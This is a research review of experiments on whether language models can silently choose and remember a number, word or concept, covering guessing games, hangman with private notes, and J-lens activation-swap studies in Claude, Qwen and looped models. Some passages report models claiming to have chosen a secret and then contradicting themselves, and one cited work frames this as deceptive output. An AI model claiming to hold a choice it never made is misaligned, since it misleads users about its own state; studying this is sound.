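Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They use "latent state persistence" to mean the ability to create a piece of information, keep it and work with it over several steps without writing it down. In their number-guessing game, they asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then inserted a scripted reply saying that it had. The model then had to answer a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, each time in a separate conversation.

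If a player chooses before hearing the question and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to one:

Σ P(yes to "Is it *i*?") = Σ P(the chosen number is *i*) = 1

Suppose a person picks 7 in 40 percent of games, 3 in 20 percent, and each of the other eight numbers in 5 percent. When asked "Is it 7?", the person will say yes in 40 percent of games, and the yes rate for every other number will likewise match how often the person picks it. These rates add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 8 × 0.05 = 1. A preference for 7 doesn't change the total, because picking 7 more often means picking other numbers less often.

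For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning that they said no to almost every number. "No" is the safest answer to any one question, since a guess is usually wrong, but a model that had chosen a number could not truthfully answer no to all ten.

A few models had totals close to one. The total was 0.98 for the smallest Llama model and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the number 7 accounting for 0.605 of GPT-4o's total. But a total of one does not prove that a model made a choice, because a program that says yes at random one time in ten would also reach it. GPT-4o's total for ten numbers was probably close to one by coincidence, since its total changed with the range of numbers. It was 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 1.6 for numbers up to 5, and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, whereas a player with a fixed choice would score one for every range.

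### A yes-no game and a mind-reading trick

In the second experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions that compared it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness. A game ended in failure when none of the 60 objects in the experiment fit all the answers, for example, if the model said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

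GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, on average after about 41 questions. GPT-4o got through 13.5 percent of its games. The team then gave GPT-4o various kinds of help:

| What the prompt supplied | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13.5% |
| The correct ranking of the objects | 3% |
| The object the model was supposed to have in mind | 21% |
| Both | 27.5% |

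When the prompt already contained the ranking, adding the object raised the success rate from 3 to 27.5 percent, so the lack of a fixed object seems to matter. But GPT-4o still failed most games when the prompt contained both and it had nothing to remember. A player who makes a contradictory comparison on one question in 200 would get through all 250 questions only about 29 percent of the time (0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29). The game therefore tests careful comparison as well as memory, and failing it is weak evidence that a model had nothing in mind.

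The third experiment used a magic trick in which the performer seems to read a volunteer's mind. The model had to think of four numbers in order, say 2, 7, 5, 9, and repeat them to make eight. It then had to move the first number to the end, which gives 7, 5, 9, 2, 7, 5, 9, 2. Next, it had to move the first three numbers somewhere into the middle, which puts a 2 at the front and leaves a 2 at the end. The model had to set the front number aside and carry out several more moves and removals, which always leave only the number that was at the end. Finally, it had to name the remaining number and the one it had set aside. The two should match whatever the four numbers were.

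Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did best, with matching numbers in 26 percent of 150 trials. Nine of the other ten models with a score matched in less than 6 percent. Some of the matches may have been luck, since a model that tends to say "seven" will sometimes say it twice. Asking the models to reason in writing helped most of them, and models trained to reason at length before answering sometimes did far better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 97 percent, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36 percent.

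Huang and colleagues attribute this success to the model using its reasoning text as a scratchpad. Another reason not to count it as a silent choice is that the model's earlier replies, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", came from a script. A reasoning model could therefore invent four numbers after the last instruction, work through the whole trick at once, and answer perfectly without having had any numbers in mind earlier.

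### Where could a silent choice be?

In principle, the text a language model has in context fully determines its calculations. Chance enters only when the program picks the next token from the model's scores. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the text also determines the key-value cache. If a model is asked to choose a number silently in two games, and the text is identical up to and including its reply of "Done", its activations are identical too, so it can't have 3 in mind in one game and 8 in the other.

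Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it chose earlier. Shkolnikov asked two recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The conversation up to the final question was the same every time, yet the models spread their answers across the options. When the prompt instead told them that their secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. The models could evidently retrieve a secret stated in the text, so their answers varied in the first test because they had no particular choice to retrieve.

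This reasoning rules out only choices that vary between identical conversations. A model could still settle on 7 every time it reads a particular prompt, or work out a number from the exact wording, and then stick to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *there is no one there a simple experiment to convince* argues that this should be easy in principle, because an early layer could represent the number and attention could retrieve it later. Another commenter suggests that a model might fail either because it cannot store a number silently or because it has no way to pick one at random without writing a token.

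The post describes a test for a repeatable choice. Its author set the temperature, which controls how much chance there is in picking tokens, to zero, so that the model always picked the highest-scoring token. The author then continued the same conversation in two ways, each with a different first question. A Mistral model's answers indicated a number above fifty in one continuation and fifty or less in the other. Both continuations started from the same state, so the two answers cannot both be true of one fixed number. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in the same way. Models on commercial servers can give slightly different results even at temperature zero, but the author checked that the Mistral model's results were repeatable.

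Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over whole games in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They asked models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten things and then answer yes-no questions. After each answer, they asked which item the model had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the question did not affect the main game. GPT-4o named a different item than it had the previous time on 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with things. All the models changed items at least once in nearly every game. Versions that reasoned before answering changed less often in some cases and more often in others.

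Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that each new question changes the model's state, so a changed answer does not show that the model had an earlier belief that then changed. When Shkolnikov put a secret choice in the prompt, the drift fell almost to zero. The objection seems right, and it further weakens the case for a silent choice. If the models had chosen an item at the start and could report it, their answers should have stayed the same.

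### Consistent answers without a choice

Even a model that never contradicts itself may not have chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this with Bulls and Cows, a game in which one player, the host, thinks of a number with five different digits and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

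A host in a number-guessing game could give consistent answers without ever settling on a number. For each guess, the host would list all the numbers that fit every answer so far, pick one at random, and score the guess against it. The answers would never conflict, because at least one number would always fit them all, and nobody could tell this host from an honest one by the answers alone. In simulations, games with either host lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

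This strategy is demanding because the host has to take all earlier answers into account on every turn. In the simulations, a host that ignored the earlier answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79 percent of games. A host that respected them on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number and later contradicted itself. The first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten. This is a small sample from one product, but it shows that the problem is not confined to the older models Huang and colleagues tested.

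### Hangman with private notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that the ordinary chat format makes games like hangman impossible to play properly. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But a model whose only input is the public conversation gets the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes and can't be reliably right in both.

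The argument holds only if the secret can differ between identical conversations. A model that always chose "cat" after a particular opening could play consistently without storing anything. That would hardly be a fresh choice, but researchers have to test models to find out whether they do it.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3 family. In one game the model was the host in hangman, and in the other it played a patient with an illness that a medical student had to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked it to confirm or deny one of five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed and had not given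 it away earlier. Each model played each game 50 times in each of several set-ups:

| What the model could read | Passed in hangman | Passed in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Also all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Also a short private note, rewritten at a fixed step each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The models that saw only the public conversation failed, some by denying every candidate and others by confirming several. Existing memory systems that store and search past conversations scored no more than 14 percent in hangman, presumably because the secret had never been part of the conversation. Private notes mostly solved the problem in hangman. In the diagnosis game, one of the Qwen models did poorly even with notes, so having a place to store the secret is not always enough.

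Private notes work because the model writes its choice in tokens. Sampling those tokens makes the choice partly random, and the model can attend to the note afterwards. The secret is then much like the citrus fruits in the earlier experiments, except that the model wrote the word and the user cannot see it. Reasoning models can do the same if the system keeps their reasoning. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many systems discard it after each turn, but newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers retain it. A system's success with notes is therefore little evidence that the model can hold a choice in its activations.

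Researchers can also build a memory store into the model. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes the Thought Gestalt model, a transformer that compresses each sentence into one vector and keeps the 40 most recent vectors. While writing the next sentence, it can use these vectors but not the words of earlier sentences. Each vector comes from a middle layer, and even the early layers can use it when processing the next sentence, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer.

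Small versions of the Thought Gestalt model predicted text slightly better than comparable versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that would have needed about 5 to 8 percent more training text to match them. This suggests that a store of sentence vectors is useful and that next-word prediction can train a model to use it. The experiments did not involve secret choices or show that ordinary transformers develop such a store by themselves. The sentence vectors also depend entirely on the text, so the model would have the same "secret" after identical conversations unless something else added randomness.

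### Thinking of a sport

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the best evidence that Claude represents its own choice before naming it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer" in a late workspace layer, and Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced this concept with "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

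They repeated the experiment with 14 categories, such as countries and animals, and used only replacements outside Claude's ten most likely answers. Swapping only the J-space part of a concept's vector worked far more often than swapping the rest. This is strong evidence that Claude's answer depends on a small, word-like part of its activity.

But the experiment does not show that Claude had already chosen soccer when it read the instruction to think of a sport. The researchers read the concept immediately before the answer, and a model that chose only at that point would also represent the word it was about to say. They made the swap at every token position, so the result does not show whether the earlier positions mattered. The J-lens also ranked the possible answers in much the same order as Claude's output probabilities, and the match was closer in later workspace layers. This fits a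 set of competing preferences at least as well as a single settled choice.

The rhyming experiment gives better evidence of a choice made in advance, because no prompt had named "fight" and the word affected what Claude wrote earlier in the line. Even so, Claude could have found the same rhyme again at each word rather than keeping its first choice.

Researchers could test whether a choice lasts by putting unrelated text between the instruction to think of a sport and the request to name it, then replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in Claude's internal activity only at positions before that text. If Claude still answered "Soccer", the earlier activity probably did not decide the answer. If it answered "Rugby", Claude would be using a stored concept, as it did when it reported an injected thought of lightning.

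Another test would use a passage about tennis as the text in between, which should make "Tennis" a more likely answer. The instruction to think of a sport would come before the passage in half the trials and after it in the other half. If Claude chooses a sport when it reads the instruction and sticks to it, the passage should influence the answer less when the instruction comes first. If the passage has the same influence either way, Claude is probably choosing only when it has to answer.

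## Do concepts that never reach the text affect what the model concludes?

When researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside Claude, it named rugby as the sport it was thinking of. The inserted concept and the answer were the same word. A stricter test uses a concept that Claude needs only as a step towards a different answer and never writes down.

In Claude and in at least one open-weight model, swapping a concept that never reaches the text for another often produces the answer that fits the new concept. This is strong evidence that the model uses the concept, which is one of the six tests of working memory. But in most of these experiments the model computes and uses the concept while producing a single token, so they provide much less evidence about whether it can keep information over time.

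### From webs to spiders to eight

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is a two-hop question, which takes one step from spinning webs to spiders and another from spiders to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues checked that the J-lens listed "spider" in Claude's middle layers. They then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position and let the remaining layers run, which changed Claude's most likely answer from "8" to "6". A random disturbance might also have changed the answer, but it would probably not have produced the number of legs on an ant.

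The team repeated the test with 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded much less often.

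Some failures probably occur because the J-lens has no vector for a name that takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built vectors for whole words by averaging Claude's activations just before each word appeared. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and used these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

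The intermediate concept can be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens also showed the English word "big". Replacing the English "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### Does the swap just insert the answer?

The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the vector for "6", since ants and the number six often occur together. The swap could then change the answer without a second step of reasoning.

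Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, over different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate worked only by inserting a bit of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, so Claude seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

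*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, considers a subtler alternative to two-step reasoning. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might never identify France. It might instead connect champagne with a general "Frenchness", work out separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get Paris. Changing "France" would then change the answer by altering the Frenchness, even though the model had not reasoned in two steps.

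If so, swapping "Paris" should work about as well as swapping "France" in the same layers. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate worked much better, so the reviewer considers this alternative unlikely. In the reviewer's own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so the alternative may still apply to some questions in that model.

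An arithmetic problem provides even clearer evidence against answer insertion. Claude had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. The team put the number 63 in place of different intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Calculation that follows | Answer that became most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 21 replaced by 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 replaced by 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
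| "Doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Swapping in the same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced. A vector that only promoted one answer could not do this. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space.

### The small part that does most of the work

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer. But the rest of the activation might represent the same concepts and affect the answer in the same way, so the swaps do not show that the J-space matters more.

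Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. For China, for instance, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, and then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split each vector into its J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variation, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately:

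| What the researchers swapped | How often the new answer became most likely (90 prompts) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the new vectors | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space amounts clamped at their original values | 6% |

The remainder has an effect, but it seems to matter more for reasoning than for reporting, since swapping it worked in only 5 percent of trials in the test where Claude named a sport or another item. The drop from 28 to 6 percent suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. Later layers apparently detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space, where other layers use it.

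The clamp may exaggerate this because it keeps the old concept in the J-space as well as keeping the new one out. Some of the drop could occur because "China", held at its original strength, outweighs the evidence for "France" elsewhere in the activation. The comparison between 61 and 28 percent does not have this problem, and it already favours the J-space, given how little of the variation lies there.

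### How long does an intermediate result matter?

The arithmetic problem also suggests that a model may need a result only briefly. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens ranked 21 first at about layer 71 on the 0-to-100 scale, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The team then changed these values with vectors made from average activations, without using the J-lens. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around layer 71, and changing 42 altered it only at around layer 79. Edits to 21 in later layers had no effect, so Claude had evidently finished using that number.

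All of this happened while Claude produced a single token. A person adding 47 and 38 also needs the carried ten only briefly, but could keep it in mind if someone interrupted. The arithmetic experiment does not test whether Claude could do the same.

The review nevertheless calls the place where a model stores such results a "working memory". Language models can solve some multi-step problems in one forward pass. The review argues that the intermediate results must be represented in the residual stream, because each layer passes its results on through it. By this argument, any transformer that solves problems this way has a working memory in the sense common in computing. The psychological sense also requires keeping information available for as long as a task needs it.

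Two of the experiments come closer to that. In one, Claude saw past choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made Claude either happy or sad, told it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and asked for a single letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts between the versions reversed Claude's choice in both. The reviewer found this particularly convincing because a model has no obvious reason to represent the strategy at a full stop just to predict the next token. Claude apparently settled on a strategy before its turn to reply and then used it, though the delay was very short.

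The other is the rhyming couplet, in which replacing "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light". Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that had already observed that a model has to choose its rhyme before finishing the line, and that this choice constrains the words leading up to it. They also edited the planned word itself, which changed the word before it to fit. As the reviewer points out, Claude must have worked out both which word should end the line and which word would go well before it.

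The plan in the couplet therefore affects several tokens, unlike "spider", which affects only one. This makes the plan more relevant to working memory, although the experiment doesn't show whether Claude kept the plan or found the rhyme again at each word.

Weak evidence also suggests that Claude sometimes represents an answer well before giving it. In seven prompts, a user asked Claude to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item Claude later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens list while Claude read the request. The team did not test whether altering the item at that point would change the answer, so Claude may simply have favoured the same item both times.

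### One country, several questions

People can use an item in working memory for whatever they are doing. If "France" were useful for only one kind of question, it would be more like a step in a fixed procedure. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts about a country. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic reports that Claude also gave the yuan as the currency, and argues that all the answers could change together only because they drew on one shared representation of the country.

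The full test used four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four items and four kinds of question. Four items make 12 ordered pairs, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. At normal strength, the swap made the right new answer the most likely one in only 76 trials, or 40 percent.

Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. They worked for some of the months but rarely for animals. After a failed swap, Claude usually gave the correct answer for the original item and ranked the new answer lower. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101 successes, which suggests many of the normal swaps had the right effect but were too weak.

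The result for countries is good evidence that several processes in Claude can use one representation. It doesn't establish this for concepts in general, because swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. Swapping numbers can work, however, as it did with 21 and 42 in the arithmetic problem.

These prompts also named the country, so the experiment tests how flexibly Claude can use a concept but does not show whether Claude can hold one that the text does not supply.

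### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

Claude can also use information without going through the J-space. The Spanish passage provides the clearest example, because every task in that experiment depended on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question and compared the answers:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
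| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, and Claude still detected it after the swap. Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed.

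The swap left the Spanish text unaltered, so Claude could still attend to it when continuing the passage. The text was equally available when Claude had to name the language, yet Claude followed the altered concept. The two kinds of task therefore seem to use different sources of information.

In a second experiment, Claude read a passage whose lines broke at a roughly fixed width. When it continued the passage, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet the J-lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more positions.

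The team then swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties. The stated length changed from "46" to "65", and the first letter from "F" to "S". The line breaks didn't move, as expected, because in that case the J-space held no numbers to swap. The more informative result is that Claude could evidently track the width without them.

The first-letter question resembles a working-memory task because Claude has to obtain a number and keep it available long enough to use it, without ever writing it down. Numbers appeared in the J-lens most often in this condition, so they were not there merely because Claude was about to say them.

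Gurnee and colleagues describe continuing a text and breaking lines as automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. They also suggest that one could define a language model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. To test the claim, researchers would need to decide in advance which tasks are automatic, and the team acknowledges that it has no reliable way to do this.

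The experiment in which Claude had to name or avoid an implied country complicates the division. It follows a method from psychology, where people can say a primed word without being aware of the prime, but must be aware of it to avoid the word deliberately. Removing "France" from Claude's early workspace layers made it much worse at avoiding the word but barely affected its ability to name the country.

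Claude thus still named France after the concept was removed from these layers, whereas its answer "Spanish" changed after a swap. This may be because a swap adds a rival concept that later layers use. A removal adds no rival, so later layers may recover "France" from the rest of the activation. Swaps show that a concept in the J-space can determine an answer, but testing whether Claude needs the concept there requires removing it.

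### What Claude can do with its J-space suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the J-space in general by removing its most active contents, except for the words Claude was likely to write next. They used light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation, which covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version cut accuracy on two-hop questions from near perfect to almost zero, while next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

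When ordinary predictions did change, they were often still fluent but generic. In one passage, predicting the next word required Claude to infer from context the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space contents, Claude gave a plausible continuation that did not use this inference.

The team also ran a battery of fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5 and used the smaller Haiku 4.5, without any ablation, for comparison.

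| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Performance well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
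| Much smaller loss when Claude wrote out its reasoning | Maths word problems |

The first group mostly requires choosing or finding an answer, while the second requires producing one. This fits the idea that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, but the team protected only the words Claude was about to write, not those it might need later in a sentence. The ablation could therefore damage a summary or a sonnet by removing plans for later words, even if the reasoning behind those words were intact.

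Performance on trivia questions fell sharply, even though many need only one step of recall, which Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count among the automatic tasks. The size of the drop may depend on the form of the answer as well as the number of steps.

The maths problems are the most informative about memory. Suppose a shop has five boxes of 12 eggs and seven loose eggs. To give the total without writing anything down first, Claude has to work out 60 and then add 7 internally. If it writes "5 × 12 = 60" first, it can read the 60 back from the text, which the ablation does not affect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that written reasoning puts into the text what Claude would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

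Difficulty producing long answers cannot explain this result, since writing out a solution takes more text than answering directly. But written reasoning both stores intermediate results and, according to the review, lets a model perform many more steps in sequence, because each new token brings another pass through all the layers. The ablation does not separate these two benefits.

An experiment could separate the effect of extra processing from that of written results by having Claude write meaningless filler before answering, which gives it extra passes but no written results. If filler protected its performance as well as written reasoning did, the extra processing would be the more likely explanation. If filler helped much less, the written results would matter more.

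### Do the findings hold in other models?

The best independent support so far comes from Qwen 3.6 27B, which has far fewer published experiments than Claude but which anyone can test. The reviewer's team reports reproducing the core findings in this model with a J-lens made from only 25 short prompts. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, then ran a larger set of experiments on the same model and on two looped transformers, Ouro and Huginn, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Ouro repeats all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn repeated a group of four layers 16 times in these tests.

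| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions answered correctly without a swap | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Successful swaps on two-hop questions | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Successful swaps of one concept across several questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's. The two-hop result is stronger than it looks, because Qwen could answer only 63 percent of the questions even without interference. Huginn's low scores partly reflect its weakness at the tasks, so they are poor evidence that it lacks a workspace.

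When Wang and Reid showed Qwen a passage in some language, the language's name was among the top five J-lens words whenever the question made it relevant and never otherwise. In Claude, by contrast, "Spanish" appeared about equally often in all the tasks. Both models can apparently use a text's language without relying on its name in the J-space.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* applied the J-lens to a much older and smaller model and found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Making the lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed this. In Claude, too, the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's output, but it is better at finding and altering intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 result is a reason to doubt that the method works on every model, but it does not contradict the swap experiments.

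In looped models, researchers can also watch a concept return after an edit. In Ouro, swapping a concept in loops two, three and four succeeded in 38 percent of trials, but swapping it only in loop two succeeded in 21 percent. When the shorter swap failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of loop two and fell to 44th by the end of loop four, while the original answer returned to first. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops recomputed the original concept from the prompt. When a concept stays visible throughout a model's processing, the model may therefore be recomputing it repeatedly, and ordinary transformers might do something similar from layer to layer.

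The J-lens can show a concept that a model is storing without using, although Wang and Reid also argue that it can't, because it is built from the effects of activations on later output. The lens averages those effects over many other texts, so it can show a concept that is idle in the present one, as it did with "Spanish" while Claude continued the passage. But a model might store information in a form that seldom affects its output until something retrieves it, and the J-lens could well miss that. The swap experiments would miss it too, since they can exchange only concepts for which researchers already have a direction.

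## How many concepts can be held at once, and do two silent tasks interfere?

Claude needs only one unwritten concept, "spider", to work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has. People can keep only a few unrelated things in mind at once, and doing so usually makes them worse at a demanding task. A model that could hold any number of concepts without getting worse at other tasks would lack the limits that psychologists consider typical of working memory.

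Claude appears to hold only a few concepts at once, and silent tasks appear to interfere with each other. When Claude reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them are detectable in its J-space at any point. The answer to a silent calculation also shows up less often when Claude has to think about fruit at the same time. But the list experiment did not require Claude to remember anything, and the silent tasks were tested in only a few simple combinations, so neither result establishes how much Claude can hold when a task requires it.

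### What "capacity" can mean

A language model's capacity could mean the amount of text it can read, the number of concept vectors active at one moment, or the number of unrelated items it can keep available at the same time.

The context window limits how much text a model can take in, and in current models it can be long enough for whole books. Its length is a poor guide to how much the model can use at once.

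*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, estimates how many J-lens vectors are active at once by reconstructing Claude's activations from a growing number of them. Adding almost any direction improves the match, so the team repeated the reconstruction with an equally large set of random directions and stopped counting when the next J-lens vector helped less than a random one. The count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied with the context. Together, the vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activity beyond what random directions could explain.

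Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space may be better understood as holding a single state of mind than dozens of independent items. Their reason is that several vectors can stand for one idea.

The count could also be too low. In a response included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that a model's true workspace may contain concepts for which no J-lens vector exists. The figure of 25 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of concepts.

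### Reading an 80-word list

To estimate more closely how many separate items are held at once, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens words at any workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words Claude had read were present at any comma. This number did not grow with the list, because only the most recent few words remained. At a single layer about four fifths of the way through the model, only one or two were present.

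| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Active J-lens vectors at one position and layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated list words present at any workspace layer | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at one workspace layer | 1 or 2 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude increases its effective capacity by representing different words in different layers. But the layers work in sequence, so a word that is prominent halfway through the model may no longer be prominent near the end. The six words may never all be available to the same part of the model at once.

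Lists of related words gave a very different result. After Claude had read only "shark", the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mostly animals, including some that came later in the list. When all 80 words in a list came from a single category, nearly all of them were present after Claude had read the first few.

That number is possible only because the count combines the top 25 words from each of the roughly 14 measured layers in the workspace range, which gives about 350 places. Claude could not have been remembering words it had not yet read, so the team concludes that it was representing the category, using the vectors for many of the category's members.

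The researchers then changed the category partway through the list. When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the J-lens after a single colour, and most of the animals disappeared. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within the first few words of the next block.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, writes in the same collection of commentaries that he isn't convinced of all the details in the paper's section on capacity. He suspects that some have other explanations or are specific to the models tested.

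### Chunking, displacement or decay?

After Claude reads a few animal names, its J-space contains animals it has read along with animals it has not, so the presence of "whale" does not show whether "whale" was in the list. This looks a little like chunking, but a person who remembers "FBI" as one chunk can recover exactly those three letters. Claude's treatment of related words is more like remembering what a list was about than storing its contents in compressed form.

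Memory tests with people can distinguish forgetting a word from confusing its position in a list. Cowan re-analysed a word-list experiment by the psychologist Klaus Oberauer, looking at cases where people did not know the correct answer. With longer lists, these cases were more common, and a smaller share of people's wrong answers came from the list. This suggests that some of the words were missing from memory altogether, and that people had not just confused their positions. The equivalent question for Claude is whether the names of animals it has read rank higher in the J-lens than those of equally typical animals it has not read. If they don't, the J-space has a record of the category but not of the words.

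The loss of earlier words when the category changes looks more like displacement, in which new material pushes out old. A word from the start of a block could still be present many words later, but it disappeared soon after the category changed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the new category, not to the number of tokens that had passed.

This is good evidence that the category itself does not fade at a fixed rate, but weaker evidence about individual words. If Claude represents "shark" because the list is about animals, "shark" will stay in the J-space whether or not Claude has retained the fact that it read the word. The unrelated lists can't distinguish decay from displacement either, because every new word both adds distance and introduces a new subject. A better test would be a few unrelated words followed by a long row of dots. If the words stayed present during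 the dots, displacement would be the more likely cause of their loss in ordinary lists. If they faded, the cause would be something closer to decay.

Even if the animals were displaced from the J-space, Claude would not have forgotten them in the human sense, because they remain in the text and the key-value cache, and Claude can retrieve them through attention. A person who loses the fourth item of a spoken list has no such record to consult. The animals may leave the J-space simply because they no longer help Claude predict the next word once the list has moved on to colours.

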